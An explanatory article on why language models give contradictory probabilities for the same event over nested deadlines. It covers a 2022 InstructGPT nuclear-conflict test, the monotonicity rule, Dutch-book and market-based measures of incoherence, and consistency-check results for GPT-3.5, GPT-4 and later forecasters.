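# Contradictory Probabilities from Language Models Asked About Nested Time Horizons

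## The 2022 test: one question about nuclear conflict, asked for longer and longer periods

A language model is a computer program that continues a piece of text. When asked for the chance of some future event, it will usually write a percentage. When it is asked about the same event over the next one, two and three years, the three percentages sometimes cannot all be right. A war that breaks out within one year has also broken out within two, so the figure for two years should never be lower than the figure for one. Nested timeline questions are questions like these, about the same event with successive deadlines, where each longer period contains the shorter ones.

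Consistency checks are useful because they can expose an error before anyone knows what will happen. A single forecast is hard to fault. If a model gives a 10% chance of nuclear conflict and none occurs, the 10% may still have been sensible. But if two forecasts contradict each other, at least one is wrong however events turn out, although the contradiction alone does not show which.

Siméon Campos ran an early and very informal test, which he described on LessWrong and the EA Forum, where he posts as simeon_c. Members of both forums often write about risks from AI. His post of 7 April 2022 was the second of two about InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI had recently made generally available. He asked the model for the probability of a nuclear conflict before the next year, and it gave 10%. He then asked the same question for two years, three years and so on, keeping the earlier questions and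 answers in the prompt.

The 10% is the only figure from this test in the text of his post. He published the later answers as screenshots, and in his commentary he neither repeats them nor says which rule they broke. The text is therefore consistent with more than one kind of failure. The percentages could have fallen as the period grew, which would be a contradiction. They could also have barely changed, or risen sharply after the first year, which would be odd but not impossible, and judging those answers wrong would require a view about nuclear risk.

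### How a model comes to write "10%"

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. The context is all the text the model can use when it produces its next token, including whatever the user typed and the model's own output so far.

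InstructGPT's context held only one question when it wrote its first answer about nuclear conflict. By the fourth answer, the context held four questions and three percentages. The program had no way of marking those percentages as its own guesses, so it processed them like any other text it was given to continue.

How the software picks a token depends on a setting called temperature. If the model assigns token *i* the probability *p*ᵢ, then at temperature *T* the software draws that token with probability

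*p*ᵢ^(1/*T*) / Σⱼ *p*ⱼ^(1/*T*),

where the sum runs over all the tokens in the vocabulary. Take an invented case in which the model has reached the point of writing a percentage and assigns 0.5 to "10", 0.3 to "5" and 0.2 to "20". At temperature 1 the software draws from exactly those odds. At temperature 0.5 the share of "10" rises to about 0.66, and at temperature 2 it drops to about 0.42. The formula has no value at zero, but as *T* shrinks towards it the top token takes everything, so "temperature 0" means that the software always takes the most probable token. That was the setting simeon_c preferred for most purposes.

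This example involves two kinds of probability that are easy to confuse. The stated probability is the number the model writes as its answer, here 10%. The token probability is the probability the model assigns to "10" as the next token, given the preceding text, here 0.5. The 0.5 is not a 50% chance of nuclear conflict. At temperature 0, the user would see "10%" on every attempt and would not learn that the model had assigned half of the probability to other numbers.

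A user can get a forecast directly from token probabilities. The user ends the prompt with a yes-or-no question, reads off the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token, and rescales them to add up to one. If "Yes" has 0.06 and "No" has 0.66, the forecast is 0.06/0.72, or about 8%. Nothing in how these models work forces that 8% to match the 10% that the same model writes when asked for a percentage. The nuclear test covered only stated probabilities.

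InstructGPT was a modified version of GPT-3, an OpenAI model that, according to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), learned to predict the next word on a large dataset. A model with only that training continues text, so a user who wants an answer has to write a prompt that an answer would naturally follow. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3, meaning that they trained it further, using feedback from people. They did this partly because large models could produce untruthful, toxic or unhelpful text. By late January 2022, the InstructGPT models were the default on OpenAI's API, the interface through which outside programmers use its models. Users could then ask about nuclear conflict directly and get an answer.

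### Plausible text and true text

simeon_c read the nuclear answers as more evidence for something he had already noticed. In his view InstructGPT optimises the plausibility of the text as a whole, and therefore how well each new piece fits the context, and this makes it hard for the model to produce true statements when the context points elsewhere. His other main example was a factual question about nuclear power, where the answer changed with the side that the model had just argued for.

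He thought it plausible that solving the problem would take adversarial training, in which trainers give the model wrong contexts and try to still get true statements from it.

The diagnosis is close to right for GPT-3's original training, because next-word prediction favours the likely continuation whether or not it is true. It fits InstructGPT less well. OpenAI trained that model further on human feedback and claimed that the result was more truthful than GPT-3, so plausibility cannot have been the only aim of that training. InstructGPT may well have kept many tendencies from the first round of training, but that is a guess about the outcome and needs its own evidence.

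Some of that evidence was in his first post. When he asked InstructGPT for academic references, it named relevant researchers but made up the titles of their papers. When he asked for reading advice, it recommended four books by suitable authors, but two of the books did not exist. These examples support the claim that InstructGPT would write plausible text when it lacked the facts. The nuclear test was supposed to support a more specific claim, that earlier text in the context pulls later answers away from the truth. The invented titles are not evidence for that claim, because InstructGPT produced them in reply to ordinary requests and no earlier answer had influenced them.

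Nobody knows the correct probability of a nuclear conflict within three years, so the sequence could show at most that the answers were inconsistent with one another. Showing that the context caused the inconsistency would take further evidence. An earlier answer might even have helped, because once the model had answered "10%", the context contained the figure that its next answer needed to equal or exceed.

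### What one run can bear

Each new question both lengthened the period and added another question and percentage to the context. To separate these effects, one could ask each question in a fresh session and compare those answers with the originals. If the fresh sessions gave equally incompatible numbers, the context would probably not be the cause. One could also replace the first "10%" with an arbitrary figure, such as 2% or 40%, and see whether the later answers moved with it. simeon_c described neither check in his account of the test.

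His first post gives another reason for caution. He found that the number of line breaks in a prompt could change InstructGPT's output even at temperature 0. Two, three and four line breaks all gave the same answer, but one gave a different answer, and he could find no pattern. If an empty line can change an answer, a longer prompt may change a percentage for reasons unrelated to consistency or the influence of earlier answers. However, he also reported that a forecasting question about Donald Trump's re-election got the same answer in several different wordings. The model was therefore more sensitive to the prompt on some questions than on others, and a handful of prompts is too few to tell how sensitive it was on the nuclear question.

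The question's wording is also ambiguous. "Nuclear conflict" could mean a single detonation or a full exchange between two states, and "before next year" has no fixed length unless the prompt gives a date. Two percentages contradict each other only if they concern the same event, and loose wording lets the event change between questions. A more precise version would define "conflict" and give a calendar date for every deadline.

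His first post acknowledged that he had spent about twelve hours with the model and that there was probably much more to discover about it. He had tried several examples for his most important claims there. At temperature 0, he thought InstructGPT's probabilities were "pretty good" across a broad range of questions, though it would produce no forecast on many others. He had less luck when he asked it to label other forecasts as overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. (Forecasts are well calibrated if, for example, events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.) He estimated that it failed badly about half the time, which is perhaps a little better than choosing among the three labels at random, since that would fail about two times in three.

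OpenAI also updated InstructGPT between the two posts, and he found that some of his prompts no longer gave the same results unless he switched back to the earlier version, text-davinci-001. OpenAI has long since replaced both versions. The screenshots show how one model behaved in the spring of 2022, and applying those results to current models would require new measurements.

### A larger test a month later

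Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the nuclear-conflict sequence, on InstructGPT or on a later model. The closest test from the same period looked at single forecasts. In his April post, simeon_c had proposed training a language model to forecast and comparing it with Metaculus, a website where people submit probabilities for future events. He expected plausible answers and true answers to be closer together in forecasting than in any other setting. The May 2022 forum post *Getting GPT-3 to predict Metaculus questions* describes an attempt at the comparison, without training the model to forecast.

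The experimenter downloaded every yes-or-no question on Metaculus and kept the 788 that had resolved unambiguously. The prompt introduced a knowledgeable and modest analyst, listed three sample events with likelihoods of 43%, 64% and 55%, and then gave the event in question with a blank for GPT-3 to fill in. GPT-3 produced a readable percentage for 770 of the questions. The experimenter scored the forecasts by mean squared error, here equivalent to the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower is better. The Metaculus community scored 0.19 and GPT-3 scored 0.33.

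That is a very poor result. Picking percentages at random between 0 and 100 would score about 0.33 on average, and answering 50% every time would score 0.25, comfortably better than GPT-3. The experimenter was most surprised that many of the questions had resolved before GPT-3's training, so the answers to some of them were probably in its training data. The experimenter guessed that GPT-3 had trouble turning what it had learned into numbers, and that words such as "likely" and "unlikely" might work better, but testing this would have taken another hour and $20. A reader suggested comparing the token probabilities of "Yes" and "No" instead.

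The guess could also explain the inconsistent nuclear answers. If a model's written percentages are only loosely connected to what it has learned about the event, a series of them can be inconsistent even if the earlier answers in the context didn't make the later ones worse. This explanation is not proven either. The experimenter used the most powerful DaVinci model available, which may not have been the version that produced the nuclear answers, and a different prompt might have scored better.

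simeon_c replied in the comments that he did not count the result as much evidence against GPT-3 as a forecaster. He found it normal that a model without fine-tuning for the task could not forecast, and asked whether anyone wanted to try the fine-tuning. Another commenter later put 20 of the top Metaculus questions to GPT-4, a successor model, and reported results roughly level with the community's. That is a small sample and an informal one, but it suggests that the 0.33 belonged to the models and prompts of 2022 more than to language models as such.

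## The rules that nested answers must obey, and how a breach is measured

Every question in simeon_c's nuclear sequence was about the same unknown date, when a nuclear conflict first begins. Let *F*(*t*) be the probability that this date is no later than *t*. A series of nested timeline questions asks for *F*(1), *F*(2), *F*(3) and so on.

The outcomes in which a conflict begins within two years are those in which one begins within the first year, plus those in which the first conflict begins during the second. Therefore

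*F*(2) = *F*(1) + P(the first conflict begins in year two).

The last term is a probability and cannot be negative, so *F*(2) cannot be lower than *F*(1). The same argument works for any pair of deadlines, so the probability of an event by a later deadline is at least its probability by an earlier one. This rule is called monotonicity.

The argument applies whenever one event contains another, even if time is not involved. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives an example from football. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it should give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage, because a team must survive the group stage to win.

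Monotonicity is also the only rule for nested timeline questions, apart from the requirement that each answer lie between 0 and 100%. If a model answers 10%, 15% and 30% for one, two and three years, we can assign 10% to a first conflict in year one, 5% to year two, 15% to year three and the remaining 70% to "later or never". These four numbers are non-negative, add up to 100% and reproduce the three answers. The same construction works for any list that never falls. Stated probabilities are probabilistically coherent if at least one probability distribution could produce them all, so every non-falling list is coherent, even if its numbers are very odd.

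### The risk implied for each later year

A good way to see what is odd about a list is to work out the implied hazard, which is the chance of the event in a later interval, given that it has not yet happened. For deadlines *t*₁ and *t*₂ it is

*h* = (*F*(*t*₂) − *F*(*t*₁)) / (1 − *F*(*t*₁)).

The numerator is the chance that the event first happens between the two dates. The denominator is the chance that it has not happened by the earlier date, which must be above zero for the formula to work.

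The simplest case is a constant hazard. If the risk is 10% in every year that begins without a conflict, the chance of getting through one year without one is 0.9, the chance of getting through two is 0.9² = 0.81, and *F*(*n*) = 1 − 0.9ⁿ. That gives 19% for two years, 27.1% for three and 65.1% for ten. The yearly increases shrink because the 10% applies only to the chance that no conflict has happened yet, which gets smaller each year. If *F* instead rose by ten points every year, it would reach 100% in year ten, and the hazard for that year would also be 100%.

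The hazard distinguishes the ways the nuclear sequence could have continued after its first answer of 10%. If the answer for two years was 8%, the implied hazard for the second year is (0.08 − 0.10)/0.90, or about −2.2%. A probability cannot be negative, so these answers contradict each other whatever one thinks about nuclear weapons.

If the answers for one, two and three years were all 10%, the implied hazard would be zero in the second and third years. Such answers are coherent, and for some events they are correct. For example, a nomination that lapses at the end of the first year has the same chance of succeeding within one year as within three. For nuclear conflict, they would mean that the risk disappears after twelve months, which is very hard to believe.

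A list of 10%, 60% and 65% is coherent too. It implies hazards of about 56% for the second year and 12.5% for the third. Someone with inside knowledge of a planned attack could hold such a view, though most people should not. Since the list breaks no probability rule, any argument that it is wrong has to rest on facts about the world.

### Three questions that sound alike

Before anyone counts a falling list as an error, there is a duller explanation to rule out, which is that the model answered a different question. With a constant 10% hazard, three similar questions about the second year have three different correct answers:

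| Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| Will a conflict begin within two years? | 19% |
| Will the first conflict begin in the second year? | 9% |
| If none begins in the first year, will one begin in the second? | 10% |

A model that read "in two years" as "in the second year", and did the same for the third, would write 10%, 9% and 8.1%. That looks like a plain breach of monotonicity, yet each number is right for the question the model took itself to be answering. A model that supplied the chance for each year on the assumption that nothing had happened before would write 10%, 10% and 10%, which looks like a belief that the danger disappears. (Add the words "the first" or leave them out and the middle question changes again, since a conflict in the second year might follow one in the first.)

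Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, met the same difficulty when they asked for probabilities about a stock's return on a single trading day two, five or ten years ahead. In the prompt, they told the model to predict the return on that day, not the cumulative return over the intervening years, and to assume that the stock would still be trading. Without these instructions, a model could have answered about the wrong period or included the chance that the company would disappear first.

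Even carefully prepared questions can give inconsistent deadlines. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) includes an example from its dataset, a Metaculus question about SpaceX landing people on Mars. The deadline in the title is "before 2030", but the detailed criteria count any landing up to 31 December 2030, a year later. If a tester pairs this question with one about a landing by June 2030, the order of the deadlines depends on whether the forecaster goes by the title or the criteria, so an apparent reversal in the probabilities would be the tester's fault.

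### Betting against 10% and 8%

Suppose the wording is clear and the model still answers 10% by the end of year one and 8% by the end of year two. The traditional way to show what is wrong with these answers is to bet against them. A bet of stake *b* on an event costs *b* times the stated probability and pays *b* if the event happens. Someone can also sell the bet, collecting that price and owing *b* if the event happens.

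A bettor buys half a unit on "by year two" for 0.04 and sells half a unit on "by year one" for 0.05, gaining 0.01 up front. If a conflict begins in year one, both bets pay 0.5 and cancel out. If none begins within two years, neither bet pays. The bettor's profit is 0.01 in both cases. If the first conflict begins in year two, the bettor collects 0.5 and owes nothing, for a total profit of 0.51. A set of bets that is made at the stated probabilities and profits whatever happens is called a Dutch book.

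The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that this test is exact. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) states the theorem for any finite collection of events: nobody can make a Dutch book against a set of stated probabilities if and only if some probability distribution could produce them all. If such a distribution exists, every bet and every combination of bets at the stated prices has an expected profit of zero under it, so no combination can make money in every outcome. The converse makes the theorem useful for testing models, because it guarantees that every incoherent set of probabilities has a Dutch book. As Andrews points out, if a search finds none, no further test of the same answers can show that they break the probability rules.

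Philosophers have also used the theorem to argue that a rational person's degrees of belief should follow the probability axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces this idea to Frank Ramsey and sets out several objections. An incoherent person can refuse to bet, or may never meet anyone clever enough to exploit the mistake. A careless bettor might even take the wrong side of every bet and give the incoherent person a guaranteed gain. These objections are serious for a theory of rational belief but matter much less here, because a language model has no money to lose and Andrews and Sarkar use the profit only to measure how incoherent its answers are.

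### The linear-programme measure

To use profit as a measure, one has to limit the bets. Anyone who can make 0.01 from the nuclear pair can make 0.10 with stakes ten times as large. Andrews therefore requires the sizes of all the stakes, bought or sold, to add up to at most one unit. Andrews and Sarkar adopt the same limit and define the arbitrage profit as

ℓ(*p*) = max over *b* of { min over *j* of Σᵢ *b*ᵢ(*M*ᵢⱼ − *p*ᵢ) }, with Σᵢ |*b*ᵢ| ≤ 1.

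Here *p*ᵢ is the stated probability of event *i*, and *b*ᵢ is the stake on it, negative for a sale. *M*ᵢⱼ is 1 if event *i* happens in outcome *j* and 0 otherwise. The nuclear pair has three outcomes: a first conflict in year one, in year two, and later or never. The inner part finds the worst outcome for each possible set of bets, and the outer part selects the set whose worst outcome is best. This is a linear programme, an optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. For 10% and 8%, the half-unit bets above are the best available, so the arbitrage profit is 0.01.

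The same number can also be defined without betting. To make a set of answers coherent, at least one answer must change by at least this much, and none has to change by more. For example, the pair 10% and 8% becomes coherent if each answer moves one point to 9%, and no coherent pair can be reached without moving at least one answer by a point or more.

Andrews and Sarkar prove the equality in an appendix. If the bettor knows the true distribution, the most profitable way to stake one unit is to put it all on the event whose stated probability is furthest from its true probability, and the expected profit equals that gap. The size of this largest gap depends on which coherent distribution is the true one. By the minimax theorem, a bettor who doesn't know the distribution can spread the stake so as to guarantee a profit of exactly the smallest value the largest gap can take.

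For a list of nested answers, the measure reduces to half the largest drop from any answer to any later one. The number of drops doesn't affect the score, so 10%, 9%, 8% scores 0.01, the same as 10%, 8%.

Rounding cannot explain a reversal like this. If the underlying probabilities never fall, rounding them all to whole percentages by the same rule may make two of them equal, but it cannot put them in the wrong order. Rounding can, however, slightly break the sum when two probabilities should add up to a third. Andrews and Sarkar therefore ask for four decimal places, and calculate that rounding can then account for a profit of at most 0.00005.

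### The logarithmic-market measure

Paleka and colleagues limit the bettor in a different way. Their stated probabilities are the opening prices of a market maker, a dealer who quotes prices and shifts them as people trade. If a trader moves the price of an event from *f* to *p*, the trader earns log(*p*/*f*) if the event happens and log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*)) if it does not, using natural logarithms. The amounts can be negative. Their measure is the best guaranteed total,

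*V* = max over *p* of { min over outcomes of Σᵢ *g*ᵢ },

where *g*ᵢ is the trader's gain on event *i* in that outcome. The price moves against the trader as the trade grows, so the profit stays finite without any limit on stakes.

Their name for the rule behind monotonicity is Consequence: if one event implies another, the implied event needs at least as high a probability. They calculate *V* for this check numerically, but for a reversed pair one can get it by hand from the formula they derive for two wordings of the same question,

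*V* = −2 log(√(*f*₁*f*₂) + √((1 − *f*₁)(1 − *f*₂))).

The formula carries over because the trader's best move is still to bring both prices to the same number, as if the questions were identical. For prices of 10% and 8%, that number is about 8.95%. The trader then gains about 0.0012 if a conflict begins in year one or if none begins within two years. Because the questions are not identical, a third outcome is possible, in which the first conflict begins in year two and the trader gains about 0.124. This gain is larger than the other two, so the guaranteed amount doesn't change, and *V* is about 0.0012.

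Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed when *V* is 0.01 or more. The nuclear pair's *V* is well below that, so the pair passes even though it breaks monotonicity. The table shows its scores on both measures, along with those of some other reversals.

| Earlier deadline, then later | Linear-programme profit | Logarithmic-market profit | Result at the 0.01 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, then 48% | 0.010 | 0.0004 | pass |
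| 10%, then 8% | 0.010 | 0.0012 | pass |
| 10%, then 5% | 0.025 | 0.0093 | pass |
| 50%, then 40% | 0.050 | 0.0102 | fail |
| 0.9%, then 0.1% | 0.004 | 0.0040 | pass |

The linear-programme profit depends only on the size of the drop. The logarithmic profit is more sensitive near 0 and 100%, so a drop from 10% to 8% scores about three times as high as a drop from 50% to 48%. Halving a small drop cuts the logarithmic profit to roughly a quarter, so a model can lower its probability from 10% to 5% when it should have raised it and still pass. If the earlier answer is below about 1%, no later answer can be low enough to fail, so the check can't detect these contradictions in forecasts of catastrophes that rare.

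Paleka and colleagues deliberately tolerate small violations. They argue that an election model that gives a candidate 48% on one run and 50% on another is not worthless, and they wanted a measure that grows smoothly with the size of the error. They set the threshold to match a forecaster who gives the two main American parties a combined 110% chance of winning the presidency. This is reasonable for comparing noisy forecasters, but it means that their failure rates include only fairly large contradictions. The share of pairs that break the rule at all must be at least as high as the reported failure rate.

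Their paper also has a statistical check, which starts from a forecaster who simulates the world 400 times and reports how often each event occurs. The score for a reversed pair is

*v* = (*f*₁ − *f*₂) / √(*f*₁(1 − *f*₁) + *f*₂(1 − *f*₂) + 0.001),

and the limit is 0.129. The nuclear pair scores about 0.049 and passes again. At 10% and 5% the score is about 0.134, so that pair narrowly fails here after narrowly passing on the market measure. The check assumes independent errors, as if the forecaster ran fresh simulations for every question. With one set of simulations for both deadlines, every run with a conflict by year one would also count towards year two, and no reversal could occur. The allowance makes sense for a model that answers each question separately, and rather less for one that can see its earlier answer.

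The figure 0.01 means different things across these papers. In the linear programme, it is the nuclear pair's profit per unit of stake. In the logarithmic market, it is the threshold for passing and is measured in different units, so the two numbers are not directly comparable.

### Coherent and wrong

Incoherent forecasts lose accuracy as well as imaginary bets. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) proves that for any incoherent forecast, some coherent forecast scores better in every possible outcome. The theorem covers every continuous proper scoring rule, such as squared error. A rule is proper if forecasters expect their best score only when they report the probability they believe. For example, under squared error, someone who believes 60% expects a penalty of 0.24 for saying 60% and 0.2425 for saying 65%. Under absolute error, which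 isn't proper, the same person would expect a lower penalty for reporting a probability above 60%.

For the nuclear pair, 9% and 9% is such a replacement. These are the sums of the two squared errors:

| First conflict begins | Penalty for 10% and 8% | Penalty for 9% and 9% |
|---|---|---|
| in year one | 1.6564 | 1.6562 |
| in year two | 0.8564 | 0.8362 |
| later or never | 0.0164 | 0.0162 |

The gain is tiny unless the conflict begins in year two, but it is positive in every row. Predd and colleagues assume that the total penalty is the sum of the penalties for the separate events, as it is here. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) extends the result to scoring rules that need not be sums.

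Coherent forecasts can still be inaccurate. The theorem compares an incoherent forecast with some particular coherent one, and most coherent forecasts are no improvement. If no conflict begins within two years, a coherent forecast of 90% by year one and 95% by year two has a penalty of about 1.71, more than a hundred times that of the incoherent 10% and 8%. Yet no other forecast beats 90% and 95% in every outcome, so only evidence about the world can show that they are bad. Andrews and Sarkar give a more extreme example of a perfectly coherent forecaster, one who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%.

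Answering 50% to every question is another easy way to do well. Paleka and colleagues note that it passes several of their checks, including the one that compares a question with its negation. It also passes the monotonicity check, because the probability never falls as the time horizon lengthens.

Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, wrote a guest post for the economics site Econlib about online commenters who say that nobody can put a meaningful probability on an unprecedented event, and that the chance of a total nuclear war in the next century is therefore 50/50. He suggests asking them for the probability of a war in the next 100 years, of a war in the 100 years after that, and of at least one war in the whole 200 years. They have to say 50/50 each time, which he says is contradictory.

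He is nearly right. If the two centuries were independent, the answer for the whole period would be 75%. But all three answers can be 50% if a war happens in one century exactly when one also happens in the other. Nobody believes that, but no Dutch book can be made against those three answers alone. Asking the commenters for the chance that the first century passes without a war and the second has one can expose the problem. The chance for the whole 200 years is the sum of this and the chance for the first century, so their own answers force it to be zero. If they say 50% again, a bettor can sell a third of a unit on "the first century" and a third on "only the second", buy a third on "the whole 200 years", and make about 0.17 units whatever happens.

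## What tests find when each question is asked separately

The 2022 nuclear test did not include the control of asking every question in a fresh session, where the model cannot see its other answers. If two answers still contradict each other under this control, an earlier answer in the context cannot be the cause.

Contradictions can still have other causes. The software may have drawn an unlikely token in one session, or the model may have started from different facts in each session. In many of the tests below, the model also writes out its reasoning before its answer, and that reasoning becomes part of the context. The final number could therefore still depend partly on how well it fits the earlier text, but only text from the same session.

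Separate sessions also provide the baseline needed to judge how a shared session affects consistency. Suppose a model contradicts itself on 20% of question sets when it answers the questions separately. If the rate rises to 30% in a shared session, the shared text has probably made the model less consistent. If it falls to 10%, the earlier answers have probably helped the model stay consistent.

### Everest climbers and sprint records

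Fluri and colleagues ran such a test in 2023 on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. For their monotonicity check they prepared 50 questions, some with GPT-4's help, and asked each one about 2025, 2028, 2032, 2036 and 2040. The questions covered sports records, the number of people who accomplish some feat, and running totals of events. For example, the number of people who have ever climbed Mount Everest cannot fall over time, and the men's 100-metre record cannot get slower (leaving aside records annulled for doping).

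These questions are directly about deadlines, but the answers are quantities rather than probabilities. Everyone who has climbed Everest by 2028 will still have climbed it by 2032, so the totals are nested like the periods in the nuclear test. A model that gives a lower total for 2032 than for 2028 has contradicted itself about successive deadlines. It might do better or worse with percentages.

The prompt contained one worked example, about how many people will have climbed all fourteen of the world's 8,000-metre peaks by 2030. It starts from 44 people in 2021, adds 2.5 a year for nine years and arrives at 67. A model that followed this recipe with the same starting figure and the same rate every time would never break the rule. In a fresh session, however, it has to come up with both numbers again. Suppose that it assumes three new climbers a year when the question is about 2032, and two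 a year when the question is about 2036. It will answer 77 for 2032 and 74 for 2036. I.e., two reasonable-looking calculations can contradict each other with no shared text at all. (The case is invented, but the arithmetic is the kind that the prompt encouraged.)

Fluri and colleagues scored each set of five answers using Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, which compares the order of the answers with the order of the years. ρ is 1 if the order is right and −1 if it is completely reversed. They calculated the violation score as (1 − ρ)/2 and counted a score above 0.2 as a "strong" violation.

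This threshold is lenient. If all five answers differ and a model swaps two neighbouring years, it scores only 0.05. Swapping 2025 with 2032 gives exactly 0.2, which still doesn't count as a strong violation. The size of a drop doesn't affect the score, so a drop of one climber is treated the same as a drop of a thousand. The score also penalises some answers that break no rule. If a model predicts the same sprint record for the first four years and a faster one for 2040, the usual treatment of ties gives a score of about 0.15. The counts of strong violations are therefore easier to interpret than the average scores.

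The table gives those counts at temperature 0 for their four forecasting checks, with a note on what it takes to reach 0.2 on each.

| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 | What a score of 0.2 means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | 42.0% | 16.0% | the rank correlation is 0.6 |
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% | an event and its opposite add up to 80% or 120% |
| Paraphrase | 30.8% | 12.5% | the highest and lowest of four wordings are 20 points apart |
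| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% | two products that should be equal differ by 0.04 |

GPT-3.5-turbo failed the monotonicity test on 21 of the 50 questions, and GPT-4 failed it on 8. GPT-4 did slightly worse on monotonicity than on negation and paraphrase, but far better than on Bayes' rule.

I would not read much into the ranking of the checks, because the thresholds are so different.

Bayes' rule requires that P(A given B) × P(B) equal P(B given A) × P(A), and Fluri and colleagues score violations by taking the square root of the gap between the two products. Suppose a model gives the Republicans a 50% chance of winning the presidency and, if they do, a 60% chance of also winning the popular vote, which implies a 30% chance of both. If its answers to the reversed questions imply 34%, the score is 0.2. Because the square root enlarges small gaps, it partly explains the high failure rates on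 this check. It is safer to compare the two models on the same check. On monotonicity, GPT-4 failed less than half as often as GPT-3.5-turbo.

Some failures came from misreading. GPT-3.5-turbo sometimes missed the word "not" in a negated question, or reasoned about the right event and then reported the probability of the opposite one. GPT-4 handled negation correctly. Misreading could also affect the monotonicity results. One question is how many new medicines the American drug regulator will approve "by the year X". If a model interpreted this as approvals during that year alone, its answers could fall from one year to the next without being inconsistent.

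### How much is noise

A model can also contradict itself because its answers vary from one run to the next. OpenAI's models varied slightly even at temperature 0, so Fluri and colleagues ran each query three times and took the median. At temperature 0.5 they ran it six times.

The researchers then repeated the paraphrase test on GPT-3.5-turbo, asking each question four times in the same wording instead of in four different wordings. Only 6% of these sets showed a strong violation, compared with about 30% of the sets with paraphrases. Randomness in the model's answers therefore accounted for less than a fifth of the strong violations in the paraphrase test.

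There is less evidence on whether noise explains the monotonicity failures. For a few questions, Fluri and colleagues plotted the spread of GPT-4's repeated answers for each year. In some cases, choosing one answer from each year's spread could produce a monotonic sequence, but in at least one case no choice could. Noise may therefore explain some of the deadline failures but not all of them. At temperature 0.5, GPT-3.5-turbo's rate of strong monotonicity violations dropped from 42% to 26%, and GPT-4's from 16% to 12%. Fluri and colleagues saw no significant effect of temperature across their checks, but taking the median of six varied answers may have removed some errors that remained in the median of three nearly identical ones.

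They argue that a model whose answers contradict each other at random is no more trustworthy for high-stakes decisions than one whose answers do so systematically. That is fair from the user's point of view, but the distinction matters for finding the cause, because averaging over many runs would remove random contradictions and leave systematic ones.

Two other experiments in their paper offer a comparison for the 42%. In one, they asked GPT-3.5-turbo to decide on bail for 1,560 suspects and then altered the suspects' criminal records. In 78 cases, or 5%, the model denied bail but would have granted it to the same suspect with a worse record. These decisions also break an ordering rule, but the rate is far lower. Fluri and colleagues suggest that the model can apply a simple rule because each suspect is described by only a few features. The answers were also limited to yes, no and undecided,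 so small changes in the model's judgment would rarely change its answer.

The other experiment tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays better than any human and rates positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns or castling rights does not change the game, but Leela's ratings of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of 200,000 such positions. Leela does not continue text, so a preference for plausible text cannot explain the differences. A program that learns to evaluate each input separately can give contradictory answers without such a preference, and the same may be true of language models.

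### Ten checks on probabilities

In 2024, Paleka and colleagues tested yes-or-no forecasts instead of quantities. They collected 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and generated a larger set from news articles. All of these questions had known outcomes from the summer of 2024, after every tested model's training data ended. They also generated 900 questions about events up to 2028.

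GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then turned these base questions into sets whose answers must satisfy a rule. It could write the negation of one question, or combine two questions, P and Q, into "P and Q" or "P or Q". To avoid absurd combinations, such as SpaceX's valuation given Sri Lanka's rice harvest, a model scored 2,000 candidate pairs for relevance, and the pipeline kept the top 200 for each check. Another model call rejected sets that lacked the intended logical structure. The forecasting model received each question in a separate query.

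Paleka and colleagues built their forecasters from OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o1-mini and o1-preview, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1. Some forecasters gave only a number, while others reasoned first. Most answered 5,000 sets of questions. The table shows how often three of the models failed each check, as judged by the logarithmic-market measure with its threshold of 0.01.

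| Check | Rule | o1-mini, news questions | GPT-4o mini, news questions | GPT-4o, 2028 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence | if P implies Q, Q is at least as probable | 18% | 10% | 7% |
| Negation | P and "not P" add up to 100% | 52% | 43% | 49% |
| Paraphrase | two wordings get the same probability | 53% | 27% | 37% |
| And | "P and Q" stays within the limits set by P and Q | 23% | 20% | 23% |
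| Or | "P or Q" stays within the limits set by P and Q | 48% | 13% | 36% |
| AndOr | P + Q = "P or Q" + "P and Q" | 57% | 38% | 46% |
| But | "P or Q" = P + "Q but not P" | 63% | 75% | 58% |
| Cond | P × "Q given P" = "P and Q" | 66% | 88% | 66% |
| CondCond | the same rule with three events | 54% | 85% | 65% |
| ExpEvidence | P is the weighted average of "P given Q" and "P given not Q" | 45% | 27% | 35% |

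Consequence, the rule behind monotonicity, has the lowest failure rate in every column. On the questions from forecasting sites, o1-mini failed it 27% of the time, slightly more often than it failed And.

Random error could produce rates this low, so they may not reflect any special grasp of implication. An equality check fails whichever of the two answers is too high relative to the other, but Consequence fails only if the answers are in the wrong order. If P and Q are equally probable and the model's errors on them are random, the answers will be in the wrong order half the time. Since a reversed pair gets the same score as two conflicting paraphrases, the failure rate for Consequence should then be about half the rate for Paraphrase. For o1-mini on the forecasting-site questions, half of the Paraphrase rate is 28%, and the Consequence rate is 27%. The other three Consequence rates are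 further below half, as one would expect when Q is clearly more probable than P. The comparison is rough because the checks use different questions.

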